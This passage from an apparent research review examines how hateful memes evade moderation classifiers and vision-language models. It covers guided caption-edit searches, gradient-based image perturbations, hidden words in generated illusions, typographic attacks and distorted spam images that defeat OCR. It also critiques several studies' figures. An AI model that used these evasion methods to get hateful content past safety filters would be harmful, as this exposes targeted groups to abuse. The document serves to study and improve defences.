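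The researchers also tried the "love" attack on Google's Perspective, a service that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. The attack lowered the scores of nine insulting sentences from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37, below the 0.40 limit under which Perspective called a text unlikely to be toxic. The researchers did not report scores for removing the spaces alone, so how much "love" contributed is unknown here too.

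Multimodal classifiers are unlikely to fail in the same way when spaces are missing, because their tokenisers split an unfamiliar string into known pieces instead of discarding it. The 2018 results are a better guide to which kinds of error matter than to how badly those errors affect a meme classifier.

### Character edits by access level

Evtimov and colleagues tested six multimodal classifiers on the Hateful Memes dataset. For attackers without access to any model, they edited the captions at random. For the others, they used a guided search:

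1. The program makes many copies of the caption, each with one small random edit.
2. It discards any copy that differs too much from the original.
3. A classifier scores the remaining copies together with the unchanged picture.
4. If a copy produces the wrong label, the search stops. Otherwise the program keeps the copies that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right label, and edits those again.

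An attacker with full access uses the target classifier in the third step, while one with dataset access uses a substitute. The search needs only the classifier's scores, not its weights, so anyone who could submit memes to a system and see its scores could run the "full-access" version.

The researchers set the limits on edits at 0.07 for light changes, 0.2 for medium and 0.5 for heavy, apparently as shares of the caption's length. "Love the way you smell today" has 28 characters, so these limits would allow one, five and fourteen edits. (The heavy random edits had no limit.)

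For images, they used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every pixel in the direction that most helps the attacker:

*new image = Proj(image − α × gradient of the attacker's loss)*

The loss is small when the attack is close to succeeding. *α* sets the size of each step, and *Proj* clips each pixel's total change from its original value to at most 0.1, or a tenth of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

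The table gives the flip rates.

| Attacker | Caption edits | Image changes |
|---|---|---|
| No access, no skill | 9–15% (light) | 5–8% (Gaussian noise) |
| No access, technical skill | – | 12–17% |
| Feature-extractor access | – | 45% (region features) |
| Dataset access | 16–19% | 44% |
| Full access | 25–30% | 98% (grid features), about 24% (region features) |

Heavy random edits also flipped 25–30% of correct verdicts. These edits left no readable message, so they approximate a case where OCR returns pure garbage and the picture stays intact. The picture may have been enough for some of the correct verdicts that did not change. But a classifier might also label any meme with unreadable text harmless, which would leave its verdicts on harmless memes correct and let hateful ones through. Evtimov and colleagues do not report the two classes separately.

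The 24% figure for full access to region-feature models is low more because the attack was weak than because the defence was strong, and the researchers call it a lower bound. The attacker cannot calculate gradients through the step in which the object detector discards duplicate boxes. The researchers therefore computed one misleading feature vector and then altered the picture until the detector produced that vector for its boxes. An attacker with full access could also use the attack that needs only the feature extractor, which reached 45%. However, that attack requires a second meme with the same caption and the opposite label, so the researchers could measure it on only 483 memes.

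Altering both the caption and the image caused more errors. When the attacker had access to the dataset, this flipped 73% of correct verdicts for a model that joins text and image vectors end to end, and 67% for an early-fusion model with grid features. These were the two worst-affected models, while the 44% for images alone is an average, so the figures do not show whether the two attacks reinforced each other.

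All these rates come from weak classifiers, with clean accuracy between 58.8% and 63.2% on a test where guessing gives about 50%. Many of their correct predictions were probably close to the threshold or right by luck, which makes them easy to overturn. The attacks might overturn fewer correct predictions from a better classifier.

### Caption and image noise on PrideMM

In *Rainbow Noise*, Tong and colleagues tested stronger classifiers on 1,003 memes from PrideMM. MemeCLIP trains small layers on top of CLIP's image and text encoders, whose weights stay fixed. MemeBLIP2 does much the same with the newer BLIP-2 encoders. The researchers compared both with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose vision-language model from OpenAI. They did not train any of the three on altered memes.

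The researchers used HotFlip to make targeted character edits to the captions, and back-translation to translate them into another language and back. They changed the images with universal perturbations, common corruptions such as blur and noise, and AugMix, which layers several mild distortions. A universal perturbation is a single pattern designed to mislead many models on many images. The table gives accuracy in percent. It has two clean rows because the baselines differ slightly between the caption and image tests.

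| Change | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (caption tests) | 74.3 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| Typing errors | 72.1 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| HotFlip | 70.8 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| Nonsense phrases | 72.5 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Back-translation | 74.3 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| None (image tests) | 74.4 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| Universal perturbation | 75.3 | 75.7 | 74.4 |
| Common corruptions | 72.4 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
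| AugMix | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.8 |

No single change lowered a classifier's score by more than 4.9 points. MemeCLIP's 3.5-point loss under HotFlip is a net loss of about 35 memes, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than about 320 verdicts had changed. GPT-4.1's one-point gain under HotFlip is a net gain of ten memes, which would be significant only if no more than 26 verdicts had changed. Tong and colleagues suggest that broken language leads GPT-4.1 to reason better, but chance is a simpler explanation.

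Part of MemeCLIP's drop in accuracy may come from its scores shifting relative to the classification threshold. Nonsense phrases lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points but its AUROC by only 0.001, so it still ranked hateful memes above harmless ones almost as well as before. A different threshold might recover some of the drop, though a platform would need examples of altered memes to choose it.

The results for back-translation are hard to explain. On its own, it did not lower MemeCLIP's score, but it hurt MemeBLIP2 more than any other caption change. When image noise was added, it became the most harmful caption change for MemeCLIP, with an average loss of 6.0 points, and the least harmful for MemeBLIP2, with a loss of 2.0 points. MemeBLIP2 scored higher with both inputs altered (73.6% to 74.2%) than with back-translation alone (71.9%). The researchers do not explain this reversal. A real interaction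 between the two changes is unlikely to run in opposite directions for such similar designs, so a difference between the two sets of captions or a mistake in the tables seems more likely.

### A scaling error

The absolute robustness scores in *Rainbow Noise* make every change look harmless because the researchers entered accuracies as fractions instead of percentages. For MemeCLIP under HotFlip, where accuracy fell from 0.743 to 0.708, they calculated

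*1 − (0.743 − 0.708) / 100 = 0.99965*

The correct calculation is

*1 − (74.3 − 70.8) / 100 = 0.965*

The printed value understates the loss by a factor of a hundred. Rescaling doesn't correct the values for the image changes. The table gives MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2 the same three values, 0.99995, 0.99970 and 0.99980, although their accuracies changed by different amounts and MemeCLIP improved under the universal perturbation. The relative robustness scores do match the accuracies.

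### The words that stay in the picture

HotFlip can make a caption string unreadable, but MemeCLIP still classified 70.8% of the memes correctly, probably because the caption was still legible in the picture. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) does not call CLIP an image-only method, even when it receives no caption string, because CLIP has some ability to read text in images.

Results in *MemeCLIP* support this explanation. A classifier trained on CLIP's image features alone reached 70.0% on PrideMM. This is close to MemeCLIP's score with corrupted captions, though the two papers split the dataset differently. Classifiers trained on text alone reached 68.6% with CLIP's text encoder and 71.1% with the language model BERT. On HarMeme, the image-only classifier reached 79.4%, while the text-only ones reached 73.8% and 71.1%. The researchers conclude that the image encoders also pick up the meaning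 of the embedded text.

Tong and colleagues conclude instead that MemeCLIP relies mainly on the caption string. They removed one input at a time from the trained classifier and measured 58.9% accuracy with text alone and 48.5% with the image alone, which is no better than guessing. But MemeCLIP combines its inputs by multiplying each number in the image vector by the matching number in the text vector, and its final layers were trained only on these products. Leaving out one vector gives those layers a kind of input they were not trained on. The test therefore shows how poorly this classifier performs without one of its inputs, not how much information each input contains. The separately trained classifiers are a better guide to that, and on PrideMM they perform about equally well with text and with images.

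If the image encoder reads the caption, editing only the string understates the harm of a text-region attack, because blurring the printed words would damage both the string and the image encoder's input. The classifier in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) could help measure the additional harm. It locates the lettering, and one of its image branches ignores regions mostly covered by text. Another branch uses the full image, so researchers would have to mask the text there as well.

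Tong and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for MemeCLIP's greater robustness. They note that the gradient of CLIP's loss with respect to its weights is close to zero when training finishes, and wrongly infer that small changes to an image hardly affect the output. A zero gradient with respect to the weights means that adjusting the weights no longer improves performance on the training data. The output may still change sharply when someone adjusts the pixels, which is why attacks by gradient descent work on fully trained networks.

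### The Text Denoising Adapter

To make MemeBLIP2 more robust, Tong and colleagues added a small module called the Text Denoising Adapter. It takes the vector *x* that represents the caption and computes a correction. A gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction to apply:

*g = sigmoid(W x + b)*

*y = x + s × g × MLP(x)*

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *MLP* is a small neural network that proposes the correction, after a step that puts *x* on a standard scale. *W*, *b* and the overall strength *s* are learned in training, and *y* is the corrected vector. (During training, the module also switches off random parts of the correction.)

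Suppose one entry of *x* is 0.50, the network outputs a correction of 0.40, and *s* is 1. With a gate of 0.1 the entry becomes 0.54, and with a gate of 0.9 it becomes 0.86. The researchers intend the gate to stay nearly closed for a clear caption and to open for a noisy one. Because the correction is added to *x*, the original information stays in the sum.

However, the training data contained no altered captions, so the gate could learn only which corrections help on ordinary memes, not how to recognize noise. The paper does not report gate values for clean and edited captions, which would show whether the gate responds to the edits.

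The researchers tested the adapter on all twelve combinations of caption and image changes.

| | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | MemeBLIP2 with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.4% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Average accuracy with both inputs altered | 71.3% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Average drop | 3.1 points | 3.7 points | 2.0 points |

(The paper gives MemeCLIP's average drop as 2.9 points, but its twelve results average 3.1.)

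Tong and colleagues call MemeBLIP2 with the adapter the most robust of the three because it has the smallest drop in accuracy. Its drop is smaller because the adapter lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. On altered memes, MemeBLIP2 was more accurate without the adapter in nine of the twelve combinations, averaging 0.720 compared with 0.709. That was the highest accuracy under attack of the three, despite the largest drop. The average AUROC was 0.779 with or without the adapter. A difference of about one point in accuracy on 1,003 memes is too small to prove that the adapter does harm, but a platform that expected altered memes would have no reason to install it.

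### Which edits resemble OCR errors

These experiments bear on text-region attacks only if OCR software would make similar mistakes.

| Edit | Tested by | Resemblance to OCR errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra spaces | Gröndahl and colleagues; Evtimov and colleagues (splitting only) | Close, since OCR also joins and splits words |
| Digits in place of letters | Gröndahl and colleagues | Similar confusions, but applied to far more letters |
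| Random typing errors | All three | Partial |
| Added ordinary words | Gröndahl and colleagues | Only if the picture contains other text |
| Emojis and decorative letters | Evtimov and colleagues | Little |
| Optimised edits and nonsense phrases | Tong and colleagues | None, except by chance |
| Back-translation | Tong and colleagues | None |

Of the edits in *Rainbow Noise*, typing errors come nearest to ordinary OCR misreadings. In the printed example, the program altered 14 of the 28 words by swapping two neighbouring letters in each, as in "waht" for "what". The word error rate is 50%, and the character error rate is about 19%, counting each swap as two edits. A swap keeps all the letters of a word, whereas OCR software seldom swaps letters and more often drops or confuses them. Both kinds of error break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, so they may affect a tokeniser in a similar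 way.

OCR errors also depend on the typeface, the background and the strength of the blur, so they may cluster in one line of a caption, whereas random edits are spread evenly. A paraphrase is even less like an OCR error, because paraphrasing would require the software to understand the sentence. Even the targeted attacks on OCR engines mostly changed words one or two letters at a time.

None of the three studies deleted whole words or lines, as happens when text detection misses them. The HarMeme experiment that withheld captions covers that case better than any of the edits in these studies.

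Pairing clean pictures with the strings that OCR software returns for attacked ones, as in the two-by-two test, would give more realistic errors.

### Why the studies disagree about text and images

Evtimov and colleagues conclude that image attacks do more damage than caption edits, but Tong and colleagues conclude the opposite. Much of the disagreement arises because they compared different attackers.

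In the first study, the image attacks that flipped 44% or more of correct verdicts were computed separately for each picture, with knowledge of the training data, the feature extractor or the classifier itself. The second study included no such attack and gave the image attacker less help than the caption attacker. It altered images with one fixed pattern and two kinds of general distortion, but altered captions with edits and phrases that the methods are supposed to optimise against a model.

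In both studies, attackers with no access and no skill did more damage by altering the caption than by altering the image. In the first study, light random edits to the caption flipped 9–15% of correct verdicts, while Gaussian noise on the image flipped 5–8%. In the second, typing errors lowered MemeCLIP's performance by 2.2 points and MemeBLIP2's by 4.4, while common image corruptions lowered them by 2.0 and 1.9 points, respectively.

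Images are easier to attack than captions when the attacker can calculate the changes. A picture has many thousands of pixels, and the attacker can shift all of them slightly without hiding the message. A short caption allows only a few edits before people notice or lose the meaning, and the attacker has to find those edits by trial and error because letters cannot change by small amounts. Evtimov and colleagues found the image easier to attack even though they describe their classifiers as heavily dependent on text, so the input a classifier relies on most is not necessarily the easiest to attack.

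The two studies also used different classifiers. Those in the first study used image-recognition networks and object detectors, which probably read little of the printed caption. MemeCLIP's image encoder can read some of it, so in the second study the picture may have compensated for a damaged string. This difference cannot explain the disagreement, because it would make caption edits look weaker on PrideMM, and Tong and colleagues report the opposite ranking.

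The effect sizes are not comparable either, because the first study reports flip rates and the second reports drops in accuracy. At 60% clean accuracy, a 15% flip rate lowers accuracy by at most 9 points, and probably by less when the edits are random.

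## Tests of vision-language models that read the image directly

A vision-language model can label a meme from its pixels alone, so an attacker has no caption string to corrupt. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that these models can still fail to read altered lettering, and can also read the words without recognising the hate in them.

### From patches to words

These models connect an image encoder to a language model through a few projection layers, which convert the encoder's output into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words (Hee and Lee, 2025, *Demystifying Hateful Content*).

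The encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so the vector for the left half of an "m" can include information about the right half. To produce each word of its answer, the language model weights and combines the vectors from the picture and the prompt, a calculation called attention. The system can classify the image without writing out the caption.

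Reading the image directly avoids several weaknesses of OCR. The model does not need a bounding box around a line of text to read it, and no clean-up step deletes characters that look like symbols. But there is no extracted text for a moderator to inspect or a spelling corrector to fix. Asking the model for a transcription only partly helps, because the transcription is a separate output, and a half-legible word may influence the classification without appearing in the transcription.

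Small lettering remains a problem. One common version of CLIP's encoder takes an image 224 pixels square and divides it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If a meme 1,000 pixels wide is shrunk to fit, capitals 40 pixels high become about 9 pixels high, and one patch may contain parts of two letters. The five-pixel LOVE from *HateProof* would be about one pixel high. Newer models accept larger images, but doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches and increases the computation needed to classify each image.

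Blur and guessing from context also remain problems, as the tests by Cheng and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues showed.

### Scores on clean memes

Mei and colleagues tested vision-language models with and without fine-tuning (further training) on labelled memes. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, were both released in 2024.

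| Model | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 65.0 | 67.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 63.2 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, four examples in the prompt | 63.8 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.6 | 85.9 | 72.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Mei and colleagues' method | 82.1 | 88.1 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
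| Best classifier built on CLIP | 78.8 | 87.0 | 78.4 | 76.3 |

Without fine-tuning, both models scored about as well on Hateful Memes as the text-only classifier from 2020. Even after ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B did slightly worse than the best CLIP classifier, a much smaller model. Hee and Lee also note that models without fine-tuning often score lower than smaller classifiers trained for the task, and that their answers can be off topic, which makes the classification hard to extract.

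GPT-4o's errors on PrideMM were mostly missed hate. Its F1 score for hateful memes was 25.8%, and its error rate was 42%. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the share of all memes that it correctly flagged:

*TP share = F1 × error rate / [2 × (1 − F1)] = 0.258 × 0.42 / (2 × 0.742) = 7.3%*

About half of PrideMM's memes are hateful, and GPT-4o caught only about 15% of those. An attack could hardly reduce detection much further, so a small drop in GPT-4o's score would be weak evidence of robustness.

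Misreading the text in the images is unlikely to explain these results, because the input also included the caption as text, as do Hee and Lee's prompts. When Tong and colleagues corrupted only the caption supplied as text, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by less than two points, possibly because the lettering in the image was still legible.

Fine-tuning on one collection of memes did not transfer well to others. After ordinary fine-tuning on Hateful Memes, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 55.2% on HarMeme, lower than the 64.1% it scored with no fine-tuning. The method of Mei and colleagues reached 81.7% on HarMeme by using labelled examples from that dataset without retraining the model. It converts a new meme into a vector, finds the labelled memes with the most similar vectors, and chooses the label by a vote among them in which closer matches count for more. A platform could in principle respond to a new attack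 by adding altered memes to the labelled examples, although an attack that changed a meme's vector could also change which examples are used in the vote.

*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, reports that its method withstood adversarial attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning did. This compares two ways of training the same models, so it does not show that either would do better than a system with OCR. Its relevance to text-region attacks also depends on whether altering the image changed the caption string.

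### Failing to read and failing to judge

On clean memes, vision-language models seem to have less trouble reading the text than judging whether the meme is hateful. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o described a meme's picture and the joke in its caption, then called the meme lighthearted, although it was labeled hateful. The prompt had asked only whether the meme was hateful. Van and Wu wrote a longer prompt that defines hate speech, explains that harmless words and a harmless picture can be hateful together, and asks for a short explanation before the verdict. They report that with this prompt, vision-language models outperformed several earlier classifiers without fine-tuning or OCR text.

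In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured both failures on 1,700 images with disguised harmful text. They collected 1,100 from the web, mainly from communities that try to evade moderation, and generated the other 600. They kept an image only if at least two of the three people who checked it found the message unambiguous. The messages cover harmful content in general, including violence, so the results are only partly about hate speech.

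Each model was prompted to transcribe the text and then decide whether the image was safe. The table gives the percentage of images each model judged safe and the percentage whose harmful text it transcribed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is Google's model, and Qwen3-VL-235B is the largest of the four open models tested.

| Text in the image | GPT-5: passed | GPT-5: transcribed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: passed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: transcribed | Qwen3-VL-235B: passed | Qwen3-VL-235B: transcribed |
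|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 98.0 | 18.2 | 80.0 | 40.2 | 90.0 | 25.1 |
| Partly covered | 98.9 | 9.7 | 82.9 | 22.7 | 89.5 | 19.6 |
| Low contrast | 99.5 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 5.5 | 96.0 | 6.5 |
| Handwritten | 95.4 | 15.8 | 60.8 | 44.4 | 73.0 | 33.7 |
| Distorted or decorative | 100.0 | 11.1 | 91.0 | 21.1 | 94.5 | 15.6 |
| Hidden in a generated scene | 99.5 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 1.8 | 99.0 | 0.8 |
| Legible, but with disguised meaning | 98.7 | 45.1 | 83.7 | 64.2 | 90.3 | 59.9 |

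Li and colleagues attribute the failures in the first six rows to poor reading, because the models transcribed so little. The figures for GPT-5 suggest that poor judgement mattered as well. Two shares that total more than 100% must overlap, so

*share transcribed and passed ≥ share transcribed + share passed − 100%*

GPT-5 transcribed 18.2% of the tiny-text images and passed 98.0%, so it must have done both for at least 16.2% (18.2 + 98.0 − 100). It therefore passed at least 89% of the messages it had read. Averaged over the first six rows, the same calculation gives at least 85% for GPT-5, 43% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 judged the messages it didn't transcribe in the same way, it would miss most of them even with perfect transcription.

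The transcription rates may be slightly too high. The paper's formula counts a response as a transcription if it contains every character of the harmful text, in any order, so a response with the word "horses" would count as a transcription of "rose". Such matches were probably rare, because the rates for text in generated scenes were near zero, but they would lower the estimates of how often a model passed text it had actually read.

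It is also unclear how much the disguises reduced detection, because the benchmark has no plainly printed versions of the same messages. A model that let through almost everything it could read might have let those through too. The images came from people skilled at evasion, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for hateful posts in general.

Larger or better-known models did not reliably transcribe more of the texts. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model transcribed 29.7% overall, compared with 31.1% for the 235-billion-parameter version and 21.6% for GPT-5. All these models date from 2025 and already have successors.

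None of these studies tested a vision-language model on ordinary hateful memes with blurred or speckled captions, given only the image. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' results on covered and faint text, and from tests of how well such models answer questions about blurred signs and documents. These results indicate that damaged lettering remains a weakness, but they don't measure how often it changes a model's classification of hateful memes.

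### Messages hidden in generated scenes

An image generator can arrange the light and dark areas of a landscape or street so that they also form a word. A viewer may first see only the scene and notice the word when the image is smaller or further away. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether moderation systems detect hateful messages hidden this way. They combined 62 messages with 30 scenes to make 1,860 images, and annotators could find the message in 1,571 of them. The researchers call these images hateful illusions.

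Of these illusions, 604 contain words and the rest contain symbols. The annotators saw the words immediately in 248 images, but in the other 356 they had to blur or shrink the picture, or use a similar aid, to find them. Those 356 images meet the legibility condition only loosely. The three annotators were also members of the research team and had a list of possible messages, so ordinary users would probably notice the words in fewer images.

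The table shows what percentage of the images with words each model flagged. Qu and colleagues averaged the results for vision-language models over three prompts, one of which stated that the picture was an optical illusion. Q16 is an open classifier for unsafe images in general.

| Model | Plainly shown words (23 images) | Words seen at once (248) | Words found with help (356) |
|---|---|---|---|
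| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 23.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-4o flagged every plainly shown word, so its failure on the illusions is unlikely to be due to misjudging the words. Among the commercial services tested, Google's SafeSearch flagged none of the 23 plain images and OpenAI's moderation service flagged one, so their low scores on the illusions are weak evidence of the effect of hiding the words.

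Many of Q16's flags may have depended on the scene rather than the text, which could explain its lead. Its detection rate was almost as high when people could not immediately see the words. Testing it on the same scenes without messages would settle the question. The set has no harmless images, so the reported "accuracy" is recall, and a model that flagged every image would score 100%.

The same problem affects the best result for a vision-language model. A longer prompt that led LLaVA-Next through the search for a pattern raised its detection of hidden words from 0.5% to 10.2%. With the shorter prompts, the model had flagged only 8.7% of the plainly shown words. The longer prompt may have helped the model find the words or made it more likely to answer "yes" to anything.

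Qu and colleagues also asked the models to name what they saw, which measures whether they can read the hidden text separately from whether they judge it hateful. GPT-4o identified 5.6% of the hidden words and Gemini 2 identified 3.1%. On 260 pictures with hidden digits and no hateful content, GPT-4o identified 7.4% and Gemini 2 identified 9.5%. Li and colleagues found the same failure in newer models. GPT-5 transcribed the message in 0.3% of their 400 generated scenes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 1.8%.

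The encoder seems to be one cause. When Qu and colleagues plotted CLIP's vectors for the illusions, pictures of the same scene clustered together whatever message they contained. The vectors were also closer to written descriptions of the scene than to the text of the message. Qu and colleagues point out that CLIP learned from captions that mostly describe a picture's most obvious content. They inspected only open models this way, so the explanation is less certain for GPT-4o and Gemini.

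### Written words that override the picture

A typographic attack exploits a model's ability to read. If someone sticks a note with the word "tulip" on a photograph of a rose, the model may call the flower a tulip. Goh and colleagues described this effect in CLIP in 2021. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) included typographic attacks when they evaluated CLIP, a more robust version of CLIP, BLIP2 and SigLIP2.

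Success rates from such tests do not apply directly to memes. In the flower test, the right answer depends only on the picture, so the note is a distraction. A meme's caption is part of its message, and a classifier should let it change the meaning of the picture. The comparable error would be letting an added friendly word outweigh a hateful caption, which the LOVE attack in *HateProof* was meant to cause. A model that reads small text better would be more vulnerable to such additions, as with the planted marks in *Meme Trojan*.

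### Defences and false alarms

Li and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-235B to examine the image and interpret any text step by step. The share of harmful images it passed fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, but the share of safe images it flagged rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. The prompt made no difference for text in generated scenes, where 99% of those images still passed. Step-by-step reasoning cannot help much if the model has not detected the text.

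Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of their images and tested it on the other half. The share of harmful images it passed as safe fell from 95.0% to 13.5%. Transcription improved far less, from 24.8% to 34.9%. With low-contrast text, the trained model flagged 75.5% of the images but transcribed only 4.6%, so it flagged at least 70.9% without transcribing the words. Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned what disguised text looks like. It might therefore flag harmless low-contrast text as readily as threats, but the safe images were ordinary pictures from the web, so the study did not test this.

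False alarms on those ordinary pictures rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. If one image in 1,000 on a platform contained disguised harmful text, the model would correctly flag about 87 of every 100,000 images and wrongly flag about 8,200. Only about one flag in 95 would be correct.

Qu and colleagues used a stricter comparison when they retrained CLIP to detect hateful illusions. Half of their roughly 3,000 images were illusions with harmless content, such as digits, an apple or a chair, so the classifier could not succeed by flagging every illusion. The best version reached 93.8% accuracy and 94.7% recall. However, the hateful images contained only 62 different messages, and a random split would put most of them in both the training and test sets, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those messages without being able to detect new ones.

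They also found a remedy that needs no training. Blurring the illusions and increasing their contrast with histogram equalisation raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The blur removes the fine detail of the scene and leaves the larger shapes that form the message. Part of the gain comes from how the set was made, since many images qualified only because blurring or shrinking them revealed the message to annotators. Even so, the size of the gain shows that these models can detect many of the messages once the fine detail is removed.

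Blur makes ordinary captions harder to read, so a platform using this remedy would have to check both the original and the blurred picture and flag a post if either looked hateful. Qu and colleagues report the gain in detection but not how often the second check would flag harmless pictures.

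## Observations of real memes and deployed services

In most experiments so far, researchers altered the images themselves and tested classifiers on their own computers. Those results don't show how often people distort embedded text to evade filters, or how often deployed services miss such text. Email spam, collections of real memes and tests of commercial services offer some evidence. However, outside observers can rarely see the text the software extracted, so they usually can't tell whether an OCR error caused a missed post.

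### Image spam

Spammers in the 2000s hid text from filters in much the same way. Filters had become good at judging the words in an email, so spammers moved the advertisement into an attached image, which most email programs displayed automatically. They often filled the email body with unrelated words to mislead the text classifier. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found attached images in 4% of the spam that reached their own mailboxes between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% between April and August 2006. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (2007) reports that image spam grew from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006.

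Fumera and colleagues proposed extracting the words from spam images with OCR and classifying them like the body of an email. They wrote that spammers were not yet distorting the text in their images but probably would. A year later, in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) copied three kinds of distortion that spammers were using widely. The spammers may have been reacting to OCR, which the open-source filter SpamAssassin already offered as an add-on. But random changes to an image also defeat filters that look for copies of known spam images, so OCR may not have been the only target.

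SpamAssassin applies many rules to an email, adds up their scores and labels the email as spam if the total exceeds 5. The OCR module contributed 3 points if it found a keyword such as "stock" in the picture. Biggio and colleagues took 1,779 real spam emails and replaced each attached picture with one that the OCR software could read easily. They then distorted the replacement in three ways, each at ten strengths:

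- They gave the pixels of the letters and the background random colours.
- They shifted the letters up and down over a background of random shapes.
- They drew lines in the background colour through the letters, which cut them into pieces.

The OCR module flagged every clean picture. With the alterations at full strength, it flagged none of the pictures with random colours or cut letters, and about 66% of those with shifted letters. The researchers chose the strongest setting so that people could still read the words, but they don't describe testing this with readers.

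The complete filter did much better than its OCR module alone. With its text classifier and internet checks on, it caught 75% to 90% of the emails at full distortion, because other rules examined the rest of the email. On 2,032 emails with their original pictures, the filter caught 80.8% without the OCR module and 86.8% with it. The module itself flagged 25.3% of these emails.

When embedded text is misread, a hateful-meme classifier has less other evidence to use than a spam filter. A spam filter can check the sending server and links, while the classifiers in the meme experiments receive only an image and a string. The spam filter's OCR module also needed to read just one of several keywords, whereas a short caption may contain a single decisive word. Platforms can use other information, such as an account's history, but none of the meme experiments measured how much that would help.

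An article from the International Association for Pattern Recognition describes another defence from the same period, which was to detect distorted text instead of trying to read it. This suits email, where an honest company has little reason to distort its own text. But on social media, people copy, crop and recompress harmless memes until the lettering degrades, so a detector of damaged text could raise many false alarms.

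Image spam declined from mid-2007 and had almost disappeared by 2008. Better filters may have contributed, as may the cost of sending large files.

### Ordinary errors on real memes

*Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much OCR errors reduce accuracy when nobody has tampered with the image, a baseline that attack studies need. The researchers collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest in March and April 2021 and labelled each one by the search word that returned it, so a meme from a search for "sexist" counted as hateful and one from a search for "wholesome" as harmless. When they checked 50 memes of each kind by hand, 40 of those labelled hateful were hateful and 47 of those labelled harmless were harmless.

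They then ran classifiers trained on the Hateful Memes dataset in three conditions. The first used 540 memes from that dataset with the supplied captions, and the second used the same memes with text from Tesseract. The third used the same number of Pinterest memes, also with text from Tesseract. The table gives the F1 score for hateful memes as a percentage.

| Classifier | Facebook memes, supplied text | Facebook memes, OCR text | Pinterest memes, OCR text |
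|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image vectors joined end to end | 32.1 | 27.8 | 18.4 |
| Late fusion | 49.9 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| Early fusion with grid features | 39.6 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| Text only | 40.8 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| Image only | 22.6 | 22.6 | 35.1 |
| CLIP image features | 55.6 | 55.6 | 56.9 |

Only the difference between the first and second columns isolates the effect of OCR, because the pictures and labels stay the same. Between those columns, the four classifiers that use text lost 2.8 to 8.8 points, and the text-only classifier lost the most. The smallest of these losses could be chance, since the sample contains only about 200 hateful memes.

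Several things change between the second column and the third. All the Hateful Memes images have a caption laid over a picture, but about 15% of the Pinterest memes are text alone and 7% are screenshots. The Pinterest labels are less reliable, and Tesseract may misread a different share of the words. Late fusion lost 9.4 points between the two columns, while early fusion gained 2.3 and the text-only classifier gained 0.7. The image-only classifier, which OCR errors cannot affect, gained 12.5.

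Kirk and colleagues describe a 12-point drop for late fusion between the two sets of OCR results, but that figure matches the drop from the first column to the third, which includes the 2.8 points lost when OCR replaced the supplied text. They also write that all three classifiers with both inputs did worst on Pinterest, but the early-fusion classifier did not. It is unknown how much of any drop came from the different kinds of meme. Scoring the three kinds separately and transcribing the Pinterest captions by hand would help to answer that.

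All the scores are low. In a sample where 37% of the memes are hateful, a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall and 37% precision, for an F1 score of 54%. On the Facebook memes, only the classifier built on CLIP's image features scored higher. The others must have missed many hateful memes even with perfect text, so a different threshold might have changed the size of the losses.

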